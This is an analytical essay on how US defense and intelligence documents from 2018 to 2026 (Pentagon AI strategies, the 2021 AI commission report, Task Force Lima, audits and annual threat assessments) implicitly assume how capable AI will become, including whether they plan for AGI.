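# Near-term AGI in US defense and intelligence strategies, 2023 to 2026

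## The documents, and how to tell what they assume about AI

The United States has published much of what it plans to do with artificial intelligence (AI) in defense and intelligence. Since 2018 the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies have addressed AI in strategies, memoranda, threat assessments and budget requests. These plans depend on how capable AI will become and how soon, but the officials who write them seldom state a view on either. This omission matters more now because the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, became suppliers to the military between 2023 and 2026. Several of them have said that they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks.

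Officials who treat AI as incremental see it as a way to do existing work faster or better, such as sorting satellite images or ordering spare parts. Those who treat it as transformative plan for AI that would overturn the work itself, the forces that do it or the threats they face. The same document often contains both views. A strategy can open by claiming that AI will remake war and then order a pilot project in truck maintenance, so readers have to judge which passage reflects what its writers expected.

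### Who writes the documents

The Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, runs the armed services and its own agencies. Since September 2025 the Trump administration has also called it the Department of War, under an executive order that made the name a secondary title. The intelligence community is a group of agencies under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates their work and gives Congress their yearly public report on threats. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, is both a Pentagon agency and a member of the intelligence community.

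Six kinds of document carry most of the evidence.

| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | Time span | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department strategy | Staff under the secretary or deputy secretary, for the armed services and defense agencies; Congress, industry and allies are a second audience | Several years, often with no end date | Guidance, with little effect until orders or money follow |
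| Secretary's memo | The secretary or deputy secretary, for named offices and commands | Usually weeks or months, with deadlines | An order inside the Department, until a later document cancels or absorbs it |
| Annual Threat Assessment | The office of the Director of National Intelligence, with the agencies, for Congress and the public | Mainly the coming year | None: information, with no instructions |
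| National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) | Congress, starting in its armed services committees, for the Department; the president signs it | One fiscal year for the money; other provisions can last for decades | Law, though the spending it authorizes needs a separate appropriation |
| Budget request | The Department and the White House budget office, for Congress | One fiscal year in detail, later years in outline | A proposal, until Congress appropriates the money |
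| Contract | A government contracting officer and a company, for each other | The term of the work, often one to five years | Binding on both sides; the ceiling value is a maximum and may exceed what the government spends |

Some of these documents are better evidence than others of what agencies assume about AI. A strategy takes little more than staff time to produce, and it is partly a recruiting tool, so its writers have reason to talk up the technology. A budget request is stronger evidence because funding one program leaves less money for others. Threat assessments cover what adversaries may do with AI. Assessing American systems is outside the analysts' job, so leaving them out doesn't show what the analysts think of them.

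A Pentagon memo can create an office. On December 8, 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, used one to create the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, also used for the office). The officer would report "directly to me and through me to the Secretary of Defense", she wrote in the memo, which OODA Loop's *DoD Announces New Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)* (2021) reproduced in part. The post was to start work on February 1, 2022 and reach full operation by June 1, according to MeriTalk's *DoD to Establish Chief Digital and AI Officer* (2021). Hicks put three existing bodies under it, which FedManager's *DOD Realizes New Oversight Position in Chief Digital and AI Officer* lists as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and the Chief Data Officer. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was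 the Pentagon's earlier AI office and dated from June 2018, according to OODA Loop.

Hicks explained the reorganization in a second memo, the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), writing that the Department had to be able to operate at the speed and scale that would preserve its military advantage. A companion text, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, left the office to settle its final roles and write them into a chartering directive. The Pentagon issued that directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5105.89* (2024), on November 18, 2024. It incorporated and cancelled the December 2021 memo, which had been the basis for a major reorganization for nearly three years. Hicks's stated reason applies as well to ordinary data software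 as to AGI, so she moved people and authority without taking any view of how capable AI would become.

### AGI and transformative capability

These documents share no official definition of AGI, and the definitions in use differ enough to change whether a given system counts as AGI. *AGI*, a short survey by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work. The survey traces an early definition to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security, which described AGI as "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to supply the intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers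 at Google DeepMind proposed a five-level scale on which the chatbots of the time already counted as "Emerging" AGI.

The strictest definition of AGI comes from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. MeriTalk reported that the commission described AGI as equal or superior to people in all cognitive domains and able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". A planner could consistently expect AGI by 2030 under OpenAI's definition and never under the commission's. OpenAI's definition can be met by machines that still do many things badly, and some of those things might be just what a brigade commander needs. Saying that a document "expects AGI" therefore means little without specifying which definition it uses.

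Transformative capability is a separate idea from AGI. The research literature uses the related term transformative AI, which METR describes as AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. Defense documents require a more specific threshold, so here the term means AI that can change the balance of power or the way the state works, beyond improving existing tasks. AGI would very probably meet this threshold, but a narrow system could too. For example, software that reliably found ballistic-missile submarines at sea would undermine a large part of nuclear deterrence, even if it could do nothing else. Conversely, an AGI that only a few users could afford to run might leave the military balance unchanged, at least for a while.

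### The legal definition of AI

Congress defined "AI" in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and the definition is now at 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024). It covers any machine-based system that can pursue "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under the definition, such a system uses machine and human inputs to perceive its environment, abstracts those perceptions into models by automated analysis, and uses the models to formulate options for information or action.

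A simple classifier that marks each frame of drone video as "truck" or "no truck" meets every element of the definition. People set its objective, the camera feed supplies its perception, its model is the statistical pattern it has learned from labelled pictures, and each mark is a prediction that influences where an analyst looks next. An AGI that a general staff asks to plan six months of supply for an army corps meets the same elements. People again set the objective, and the system takes in data, builds a model of roads, stocks and enemy fire, and recommends a plan. The definition does not distinguish between the two systems because Congress included no measure of generality or skill. A machine that chose its own ends might arguably fall outside the definition, which requires "human-defined objectives". That would be an odd result, because the law would then exclude only the most consequential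 system.

The wording comes from the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development adopted in 2019. Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, a catalogue of AI definitions, records an almost identical sentence there. Congress left out the statement that follows it, that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. An earlier American definition, in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, had five parts and was at least as broad. It covered systems that act without significant human oversight in unpredictable circumstances, as well as any set of techniques that approximates a cognitive task.

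The statutory definition of AI ignores capability, so President Biden's executive order of October 2023 adopted it but added a second term, "dual-use foundation model", to single out dangerous models. The term meant a broadly applicable model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numerical values that a model learns in training) and high performance at tasks that pose a serious security risk. The order's examples included helping non-experts with biological weapons and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, but the one he issued three days later points to the same statutory definition, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, an online edition of the statute. Readers therefore can't tell from a strategy's citation of the statute how capable its authors expect AI to be.

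### Five tests for a text

A capability assumption is whatever would have to be true of future AI for a document's instructions to make sense. The definition is based on instructions because authors who disagree about the future can still sign the same order. For example, an order to replace half of all imagery analysts with software by 2028 makes sense only if software will be able to do their work by then, regardless of any statement about human-centered values in the preface.

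A document's assumptions about AI are easy to confuse with an organization's ambitions for itself. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* of 2021 set the Pentagon the goal of military AI readiness by 2025. That goal concerns networks, staff training and procurement rules, and it would have made sense even if AI research had stopped in 2021. Labels can also mislead. In its 2018 AI strategy, the Department of Defense undertook to "transform all functions of the Department", which sounds transformative but covers matters as routine as spare parts. Since September 2026, the executive branch has used "super intelligence" as its official replacement for "artificial intelligence", without implying AI beyond human ability. Silence is hard to interpret too, because authors who never mention AGI may think it is far off, may never have considered it, or may have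 judged a public document to be the wrong place for it.

Five questions help to find the assumption underneath.

1. What time span does the text cover? Instructions that expire in two years need only a view of AI over two years. Plans for a force that will fight in 2040 need a much longer one, whether or not the authors supply it.
2. Which abilities does it describe? Worked examples count for more here than adjectives, and a list of tasks that the authors reserve for people is often the most informative passage of all.
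3. Does it plan for a sudden jump? Signs would be a trigger for review, a reserve of money, or an office with the duty of watching for new capabilities. The subject is a familiar one in Washington: as the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) records, a forum in the US Capitol in September 2025 discussed which warning signs might indicate a shift toward more general and autonomous systems.
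4. Do money or authority follow? A sentence about revolutionary AI with no budget line, no responsible official and no deadline is weak evidence of belief. The size of a sum proves little by itself, since the Pentagon can spend billions on routine software.
5. Would the instructions still make sense if AGI arrived within the period?

For the last question, an instruction that AGI would make pointless is better evidence than one that would still make sense. "Collect clean data and buy more computing power" is sound advice under nearly any forecast, so it does not show that anyone foresaw AGI. Whoever wrote an instruction that AGI would make pointless either did not expect AGI within the period or left that case to somebody else.

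### The 2018 strategy as a worked example

The Pentagon released a summary of its first AI strategy in February 2019. Its central commitment is to prioritize AI that helps personnel "by offloading tedious cognitive or physical tasks". The Department expected this to free people for higher-level reasoning and judgment, which it called "areas in which the human role is critical".

The summary has no end date. It directs the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to emphasize near-term execution and leaves longer-term technology to others, chiefly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. The summary gives no date for any expected advance in AI, and the phrase "next decade" refers to the thousands of AI experts whom public service would need.

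It defined AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, which sets no upper limit on capability. Its examples were much more modest. Software would extract useful information from raw imagery, warn pilots and drivers of hidden dangers, reduce repetitive office work, and predict part failures on aircraft such as the F-16 and on the Bradley fighting vehicle. The most ambitious example was software that generates options for commanders to explore, with the commander still choosing the course of action.

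The strategy makes only general remarks about sudden change. It acknowledges that the technology was moving fast and commits to staying "thoughtful and adaptive". It also calls for attention to "emergent effects", meaning what happens when two or more systems interact. It sets no trigger for revising the strategy and assigns nobody to watch for a leap in ability. DARPA's research campaign, AI Next, aimed to turn computers from specialized tools into partners in problem-solving, so the Department was paying for research beyond the uses the strategy describes, but it did not build plans on the success of that research.

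The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was given authority to pick priority projects, run them with the services and spread the ones that worked. The summary contains no budget figures. The center's mandate to deliver applications fits the modest examples better than the talk of transformation.

If AGI had arrived while the strategy was in force, the guidance on shared data, cloud services and testing would still have applied. But there would have been no reason to give machines the tedious work and keep the rest for officers, because machines would have matched people at reasoning and judgment. The Department also cited its 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Law and responsibility can justify that rule even if machines judge better than people do, so it is not evidence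 of how capable the Department expected AI to become.

The plan fairly clearly treats AI as an incremental development. Its promise to "empower, not replace" those who serve is harder to interpret. The promise could reflect a belief about what AI would be able to do, but the Pentagon also had readers to persuade. The Center for Public Integrity's *Pentagon spells out its rationale for embracing artificial intelligence* described the plan as an attempt to convince academics and Silicon Valley firms to help arm the military. A writer addressing those readers would promise not to replace people under almost any forecast of AI's abilities.

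### The commission of 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is a harder case. Congress created it in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, and Congress and the executive branch chose its 15 members. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The members approved their final report in March 2021, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The commission was advisory and could not order anything, but according to its *Final Report*, Congress had already enacted a number of its earlier recommendations.

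Its language was far bolder than the Pentagon's. The commissioners called computers' growing ability to do tasks that require human intelligence "world altering" and rejected "incremental toggles" to research budgets. They wanted non-defense spending on AI research to double each year, reaching $32 billion a year by 2026. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they also wanted the intelligence community to aim to fully automate many tasks by 2030. That goal rests on a dated assumption about what AI will be able to do, and the assumption is stronger than any in the 2018 summary.

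Their account of the technology was much more cautious. In the chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, they wrote that existing systems had "narrow and deep competencies" and that even the most capable were lacking in common sense. They expected researchers to work on more robust and general systems, and on better teamwork between people and machines, over the following decade. This was a mainstream view in 2021. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, also classed all the leading applications of the time as narrow AI.

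The commissioners recognized that the view might be wrong. They wrote that AI was difficult to forecast, and noted that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from human prose. In the body of the report, which runs to more than 750 pages, they also acknowledged that AGI could be dangerous and called for research on value alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match those of people. The executive summary includes neither point. Its two main time markers concern organizations and rivals. They are 2025, for readiness, and "the next decade", within which China might overtake the United States and American forces might lose their technical edge.

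So the commission expected fairly ordinary AI to have very large consequences if enough of it spread quickly enough. This position is coherent but easy to misread as a forecast of AGI, because the rhetoric is the same. Under the last of the five tests, the commission's advice splits much as the Pentagon's did. Once AGI existed, there would be much less point in the recommendation that intelligence agencies use AI to augment human judgment, but the call for a clear public statement that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons would become more important.

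### What the method cannot see

The 2018 summary is an unclassified extract from a classified strategy. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019), Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, approved the strategy in June 2018, and the Pentagon released the summary the following February. The full text may include longer-range planning that would contradict the reading above. The commission of 2021 also kept classified material out of its published work. Threat assessments and budgets have classified versions or annexes too, so a finding that "the Pentagon did not plan for AGI" can only cover what it published. Secrecy explains some omissions better than others. A government might well hide a program to exploit a sudden jump in AI, but it has less reason to hide a general instruction to thousands of managers, who would need to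 see it to follow it.

Committees write most of these documents and cut what they cannot agree on. The 15 commissioners reached consensus on their entire final report, so a minority who expected AGI within ten years could have left little trace in it. The staff's interest in AGI is similarly hard to detect in the 2021 executive summary. Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) wrote in *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways* that many on their team had followed the subject since their early days with the commission, where Ylli Bajraktari was executive director.

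Officials may also leave AGI out deliberately, because writing "AGI by 2030" into a strategy invites Congress and Beijing to ask what the Department is doing about it. An omission is therefore informative only where a mention would have been natural, as in a document that looks ten or more years ahead or a law that orders planning for future AI. Congress has since written a law of the second kind, which requires a Pentagon committee on AGI. An omission from a one-year budget or a memo about reporting lines means almost nothing.

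## AI for decision advantage in the Pentagon's 2023 strategy

On November 2, 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks released the Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023), which replaced the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy and its 2020 data strategy. Most of the text concerns data, networks, training and procurement, and it treats AI mainly as something that good data makes possible. Hicks told reporters that the main reason for using AI was that "it improves our decision advantage", according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*.

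Decision advantage means making better decisions faster than an adversary. The strategy breaks it down into five outcomes. Commanders should understand the battlespace, and planners should be able to adapt forces as conditions change. Kill chains, the steps from finding a target to striking it, should be fast, precise and hard to disrupt. Supplies should keep reaching the troops, and the Department's own business should run efficiently. Every large military already does all of this to some standard, so none of the outcomes requires AI to do work that nobody does now. The strategy doesn't describe any of the "novel operational concepts" mentioned in Hicks's foreword.

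### From data to decisions

The strategy presents its plan as a pyramid called the "AI Hierarchy of Needs". Quality data is at the bottom because, according to the strategy, all analysis and AI depend on it. Analytics and metrics come next, and they help leaders understand their field and see which variables matter. At the top is "Responsible AI", a reference to the Department's ethical principles for designing and using AI. Data governance supports the lower layers, and testing supports the top one.

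The strategy's appendix lists "uniqueness" as one of seven measures of data quality, under which data owners should look for duplicate records. If a maintenance unit records the same engine failure in two databases, for example, a monthly chart will overcount failures, and a model trained on those records will order too many engines.

The pyramid supports six goals.

| Goal | What the Department was to do |
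|---|---|
| Data management | Treat data as a product, with an owner in each field who answers for its quality |
| Business and warfighting capabilities | Show near-term results, test tools alongside their users, and give successful tools a route to wide adoption |
| Governance | Revise rules that slow sharing and deployment, within legal and ethical limits |
| Infrastructure | Invest in decentralized but compatible computing, and centralize some AI development platforms because experts are scarce |
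| Partnerships | Adopt tools the Department already has, buy commercial ones where it has none, and build its own only for needs that neither can meet |
| Digital talent | Train service members and civilians for jobs such as data steward and user experience designer |

The strategy gives a modest example of a near-term result. A user who asks for an advanced decision-support model could first receive a simpler dashboard that shows the current situation and helps them ask better questions.

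The whole plan depends on repeated feedback. Developers give users an early version of a tool to try in real conditions, then revise it using feedback from users, testers and subject experts, and release it again. The Department of Defense wanted to measure deployment time in "hours or days, not months or years". It proposed to manage the risks "not by flawless forecasting, but by continuous deployment".

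The strategy deliberately avoids forecasting technology. At the launch, Craig Martell, the first head of CDAO, said that technologies would change "next week, next year, next decade" and that what wins today might not win tomorrow. CDAO had therefore tried to improve the organization that would use new technologies, he said, rather than pick a few AI capabilities that would beat America's adversaries.

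### Which abilities the strategy describes

The strategy's running text uses almost none of the vocabulary of advanced AI. The terms "generative", "frontier" and "language model" do not appear, and "general" never describes intelligence. The closest match for "foundation model", the term for a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, is "foundational models and visualizations" in the middle layer of the pyramid, where the phrase means ordinary analytics.

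Timing partly explains the omission. The Pentagon's reviewers cleared the text on June 27, 2023, about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and six weeks before Hicks announced a task force on generative AI. Publication took another four months, although DefenseScoop reported that officials had planned it for the end of the summer. Officials could have added a paragraph on language models if they had thought the strategy needed one. But the strategy leaves out nearly every specific technology, including computer vision and drones, which the Pentagon already used, so the omission is weak evidence of what the drafters expected from AI.

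The strategy also doesn't define AI. In September 2023, CDAO issued a lexicon to give the Department common terms, and officials said they would use a glossary from the government's standards institute for AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has since updated to track the Department's progress.

The strategy describes AI's abilities in little detail. In its account, AI gives "better, faster insights" to people, who then decide. Some of it runs in real time inside military hardware, and the Department expects to write much of that software itself. The strategy has no examples like the 2018 summary's examples of failing aircraft parts or hidden dangers on the road. Its boldest forecast is that data, analytics and AI will become "nearly ubiquitous" in the Department's systems. This forecast is about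 how widely people will use the technology, and it could come true without any advance on the software of 2023.

### Official caution about language models

The Department handled generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, separately. Hicks announced Task Force Lima in an August 10 memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She wrote that the new models could produce content with a level of detail and "apparent coherence" that had previously required a human author, and that the technology "has the potential to be transformative". The task force, led by CDAO, would develop, evaluate and monitor uses of generative AI across the Department, but it could only advise on policy. Its deadlines ran from 45 days after the memo to fiscal year 2024, when the Department planned to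 have a shared environment for rapid work on language models, according to DefenseScoop.

That same month, Martell spoke about the hype surrounding language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* reported that he warned against military use of the models without effective ways to validate their output. When Hicks launched the strategy in November, she said that most commercial systems built on language models "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", according to The Washington Times (2023). She added that the Department had found more than 180 cases in which such tools could help under human oversight, such as debugging software and speeding up assessments of battle damage. ExecutiveGov (2023) reported that some parts of the Department had built their own models and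 were testing them under human supervision.

Martell and Hicks were judging products then on sale, not expressing doubts about how far AI would go. Martell complained about validation. Hicks measured the models against principles that require AI to be traceable and reliable, among other things, and a very capable model can fail on both counts. Her "yet" suggests that she expected improvement, though she gave no date. Both statements are weak evidence of what the two officials expected by 2030.

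The task force finished in December 2024. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) describes widespread opportunities to use generative AI in operations and administration, which units would have to find by experimenting. It lists technical weaknesses, including hallucinations (confident false statements), security flaws and limited testing methods, and warns that leaders should use the technology only where it is well suited. It also notes that the technology's abilities and limits were "changing rapidly".

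Most of the obstacles in the summary lay inside the Department. Even the most advanced pilot projects were short of computing power. Many depended on unusual leaders who understood the technology and could work with commercial developers. Procurement rules written for hardware did not fit software that changes constantly, and the process for approving software on military networks was too slow. Staff could also create a security risk by typing sensitive questions into commercial chatbots, so CDAO wanted to expand two of the Department's own experimental services, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT.

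By then the official vocabulary had changed. The summary quotes President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which described a "paradigm shift within the AI field", and recommends ensuring that the Department can license frontier models. It advises the Department to use commercial products and limit its own research to military tasks that those products cannot handle. The 2023 strategy already preferred buying to building, but it did not single out the most capable general-purpose models as a military need.

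CDAO replaced the task force with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which it runs with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology. DefenseScoop reported that Radha Plumb, who had succeeded Martell, said the cell would speed up delivery of frontier models. The cell's deputy director, Jon Elliott, called it the "natural evolution" of the task force, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *DOD Wants to Accelerate GenAI With AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*.

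The task force had analyzed hundreds of tasks and grouped them into 15 areas, from command and control to financial management and healthcare information. The cell was to pilot the new tools on this familiar work. Plumb argued that the effort was urgent because China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were adopting AI faster, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Neither her warning nor the creation of the cell required a belief that language models would keep improving beyond 2025.

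### The strategy under the five tests

The strategy has no end date. Its only firm deadline gave the armed services and defense agencies 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying it out, and CDAO was to review the text every year. It borrows the phrase "decisive decade" for the competition with China, but none of its instructions depend on what AI will be able to do by the end of that decade. The plan therefore requires looking only a short way ahead and, as the word search showed, commits to very little about AI's abilities.

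Preparation for a sudden jump in AI abilities is the most interesting of the five tests because the Department of Defense came close to raising the subject. In its section on risk, the strategy acknowledges that the "nonlinear evolution of these technologies" makes foresight difficult, "especially for resource planning". Its answer is to fund AI in ways that give leaders as much flexibility as the law allows. It sets aside no reserve, names no development that would trigger an early review, and gives no office the duty of watching for new abilities. A yearly review is better than none, but it might come eleven months after a change.

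The strategy gives CDAO authority to lead and commits the department to performance indicators, which is more than most statements of intent do. But the services and agencies could tailor the plan to their own assessment of the quality of their data. The strategy includes no dollar figures, so any evidence about funding has to come from the budgets.

If AGI arrived, accurate records, compatible networks and flexible contracts would still be useful, but the talent goal would be much less so. There would be little reason to retrain a sergeant as a data steward if software could do that job as well as any person. The dashboard example would also look odd, because it assumes that the advanced model is the harder thing to supply. On balance, the strategy treats AI as incremental, although it acknowledges that change might be nonlinear.

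### The case for data first, and the objection

The best defense of the strategy is that its main advice holds at any level of AI capability. No system, however intelligent, can deduce how many working engines are in a depot in Guam if nobody has recorded them. The Department holds millions of such facts that appear in no public text, and good data on them would become more valuable as AI improved, because a more capable system could do more with each fact. An organization's choice of favorite AI tools in early 2022 would have looked bad once ChatGPT appeared, but a year spent cleaning its records and speeding up its contracts would not have been wasted. On this view, the refusal to forecast was prudent because the Department could not know which abilities would arrive and could start work without knowing.

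The experience of Task Force Lima supports this defense only in part. Shortages of computing power and technical talent, along with slow approvals, held back the pilots, and the strategy had set goals in all three areas. But the task force's executive summary does not list data quality, the base of the pyramid, as an obstacle. This is probably because a commercial language model is already trained on large amounts of outside text, so it can debug code or summarize a report before anyone has cleaned a military database. The pyramid fits systems that the Department trains on its own records better than it fits ready-made models, at least until someone connects those models to the records. The order of the layers thus reflected a mild assumption about AI capabilities, which was already becoming dated when Hicks released the plan.

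A more serious objection is that user feedback works best when each step is small. Users can report that a tool is slow or mislabels trucks, but those reports will not prepare anyone for a model that can do the work of a whole planning staff a year later, which could change the size of headquarters or the authority of commanders. If a rival fields such a model first, there may be no American users to report on it. The strategy promises that each release will "incrementally reduce risk", which assumes that the largest risks show up in ordinary use.

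Generative AI was a small test of the approach. It surprised most governments, and the Pentagon improvised. The Department set up a task force more than eight months after ChatGPT's release, and a unit to deliver frontier models 16 months after that. Comparing these delays with "hours or days" is a little unfair, since that phrase referred to updates to existing software, but the objection is about new classes of technology. In December 2024 CDAO recommended that the Department "establish proactive outreach and monitoring" of advances in generative AI, which suggests that the existing arrangements had fallen short.

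The strategy could at least have required someone to watch for new AI abilities, which would have cost a few salaries and required no forecast. A defender could reasonably reply that full contingency plans don't belong in a public guide to adoption, and that nobody in 2023 could have said what should trigger one. CDAO also commissioned short stories to promote the strategy. One of them, by Useful Fiction (2024), is written as a GAO report from August 2028 on the dangers that follow when the Department fails to adopt the plan. The company stressed that its stories were not predictions, but this one suggests that CDAO was worried about the Department moving too slowly.

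### What auditors found

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (November 2024) concluded that CDAO was late with the documents needed to put the strategy into effect. The promised implementation plan was still a draft in June 2024, as was the office's chartering directive, which Hicks had wanted by June 2022. Officials blamed a staff shortage and the number of offices that had to agree.

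The delay left responsibilities unclear. The inspectors counted more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations Hicks had merged into CDAO in 2022, and the new drafts dealt with only six of those documents. CDAO and the Department's chief information officer also disagreed about the meaning of "digital infrastructure", which Hicks had told CDAO to create. This disagreement remained unsettled while language-model pilots were running short of computing power.

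CDAO disputed part of the finding, replying that its signed strategy gave it all the authority it needed and that it had already emailed implementation guidance. Its letter dates that email to March 12, 2023, more than three months before the Pentagon cleared the strategy for publication. GAO dates the guidance to March 2024, which fits the other evidence better, since the working group that was to apply it held the first of its two recorded meetings on March 28, 2024. CDAO conceded that the inspectors had a credible case that the Department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. The inspectors closed their recommendation on the plan once CDAO showed them the final guidance.

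GAO has been more generous, closing six of the seven recommendations in its 2022 report, several of them because of the 2023 strategy and its guidance. In 2022, GAO complained that the Department's AI plans did not fully describe the resources they required. The new strategy also lacks a cost estimate, but GAO accepted it because it covers the four principles of GAO's framework for accountable AI. A closed recommendation is therefore limited evidence that the Department had funded its plans.

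Another GAO review, reported by FEDweek, found that the Department had not made anyone responsible for defining its AI workforce, a problem for the strategy's talent goal. GAO also says Department-wide guidance on buying AI is still incomplete. The strategy was supposed to run on "campaigns of learning", but the Department did not require its officials to collect lessons from AI purchases systematically. In 2026 GAO recommended such a requirement, and the Department agreed.

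Both auditors checked for plans, indicators and clear responsibilities, but did not assess whether the strategy was right about AI. Their reports therefore cannot settle whether it should have planned for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They show how long the Department took to carry out a less demanding plan that did not prepare for one.

The open recommendation from 2022 asks the Department to define who does what when its organizations work together on AI. In August 2025 the Department moved CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering and ordered a revision of the office's nine-month-old charter. Some analysts feared the move would sideline CDAO, while Andrew Mapes, its acting principal deputy, said it helped the office work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). In August 2026 officials told GAO they expected to finish the revised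 charter and the document on roles by April 2027, more than a year after the "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 changed the Department's course.

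## AI in the intelligence community's annual threat assessments

The Annual Threat Assessment covers what other countries and groups might do, whereas the Pentagon's 2023 strategy covered AI that American forces would use. The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021 requires the assessment, and the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), prepares it with the intelligence agencies. From 2024 to 2026, the only year the analysts gave for the future of AI was 2030, the date by which they believe China wants to lead the field. They published no forecast of what AI would be able to do by then.

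### The one-year horizon

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) wrote that its assessment covers the most direct and serious threats to the United States "during the next year". The three later assessments repeat this sentence but add the word "primarily".

An analyst who expected AGI in 2030 could therefore have worked on all of these reports without mentioning it. The absence of AGI from the March 2026 report is evidence only about the period to the spring of 2027, and only about dangers serious enough for a 34-page public document that also covers fentanyl, Taiwan and Russian icebreakers. It is still some evidence that the agencies did not think China was months away from AGI, because they would have had trouble justifying leaving that out.

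In practice, the assessments sometimes look beyond this horizon. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) projected that the missiles threatening American territory would increase from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. The previous year's report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025), gave 2035 as China's date for a first lunar base. Analysts will evidently look ten years ahead when they can follow a foreign program through its test flights and official plans. They have less to work with on AI, because much of the leading research happens in American companies, which they do not assess.

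Quantum computing is a better comparison with AGI, because the machine that worries the analysts has not been built either. In its 2026 threat assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community gave about a page to quantum technology and warned of a "cryptographically relevant" quantum computer, meaning one that could break the encryption now protecting bank transactions, medical records and government data. The analysts described the harm it would do, called the time frame unclear and listed obstacles, including the difficulty of scaling up the hardware and the need for better algorithms and materials. They could have written a similar paragraph about AGI, defining it, describing the likely harm and acknowledging that nobody knows when it will arrive.

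The intelligence community may have had reasons to warn about a code-breaking quantum computer but not about AGI. Specialists broadly agree on what such a computer would do, while definitions of AGI differ widely. A warning about encryption is also useful now, because agencies have to replace their codes before the computer exists. Still, the assessments' one-year horizon can't fully explain the absence of AGI, because they included the quantum computer, which may be many years away.

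The Council also publishes a separate long-range series, *Global Trends*, whose 2021 edition covers the years to 2040. That makes it reasonable for the annual report to leave out distant possibilities. But the 2021 edition came out more than a year before ChatGPT, so it can't show what the analysts expected after seeing what language models could do.

### 2023 and 2024: AI among the transnational issues

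The 2023 assessment used information available as of January 18, seven weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In the chapter on China, the U.S. Intelligence Community wrote that Beijing was rapidly improving its AI and its analysis of large datasets, "which could expand beyond domestic use". This remark ends a passage on how China monitors its students abroad and pressures its critics, just after the report calls China the world leader in surveillance and censorship of its own population. The passage treats AI as a surveillance tool that Beijing might use against foreigners, which required no advance on the technology of the time.

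The foreword was more open about uncertainty, saying that emerging technologies were creating "unprecedented vulnerabilities" and making the effects of global challenges harder to predict. The report came out on March 8, and Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, testified to the Senate intelligence committee the same day (ODNI, 2023). *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment* (Haines, 2023) grouped emerging technologies with climate change and terrorism under "transnational issues", the problems that no single country causes.

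A year later, the analysts made their broadest claims about AI in the same category, disruptive technology. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) states that new models "are moving AI into its industrial age". It does not explain the phrase, which seems to mean that AI was moving from the laboratory to mass production and use, since the assessment goes on to predict "potentially huge economic impacts for both winners and followers". It also predicts unintended consequences, including deepfakes (convincing fake images, video or audio), computer viruses written by AI and new chemical weapons.

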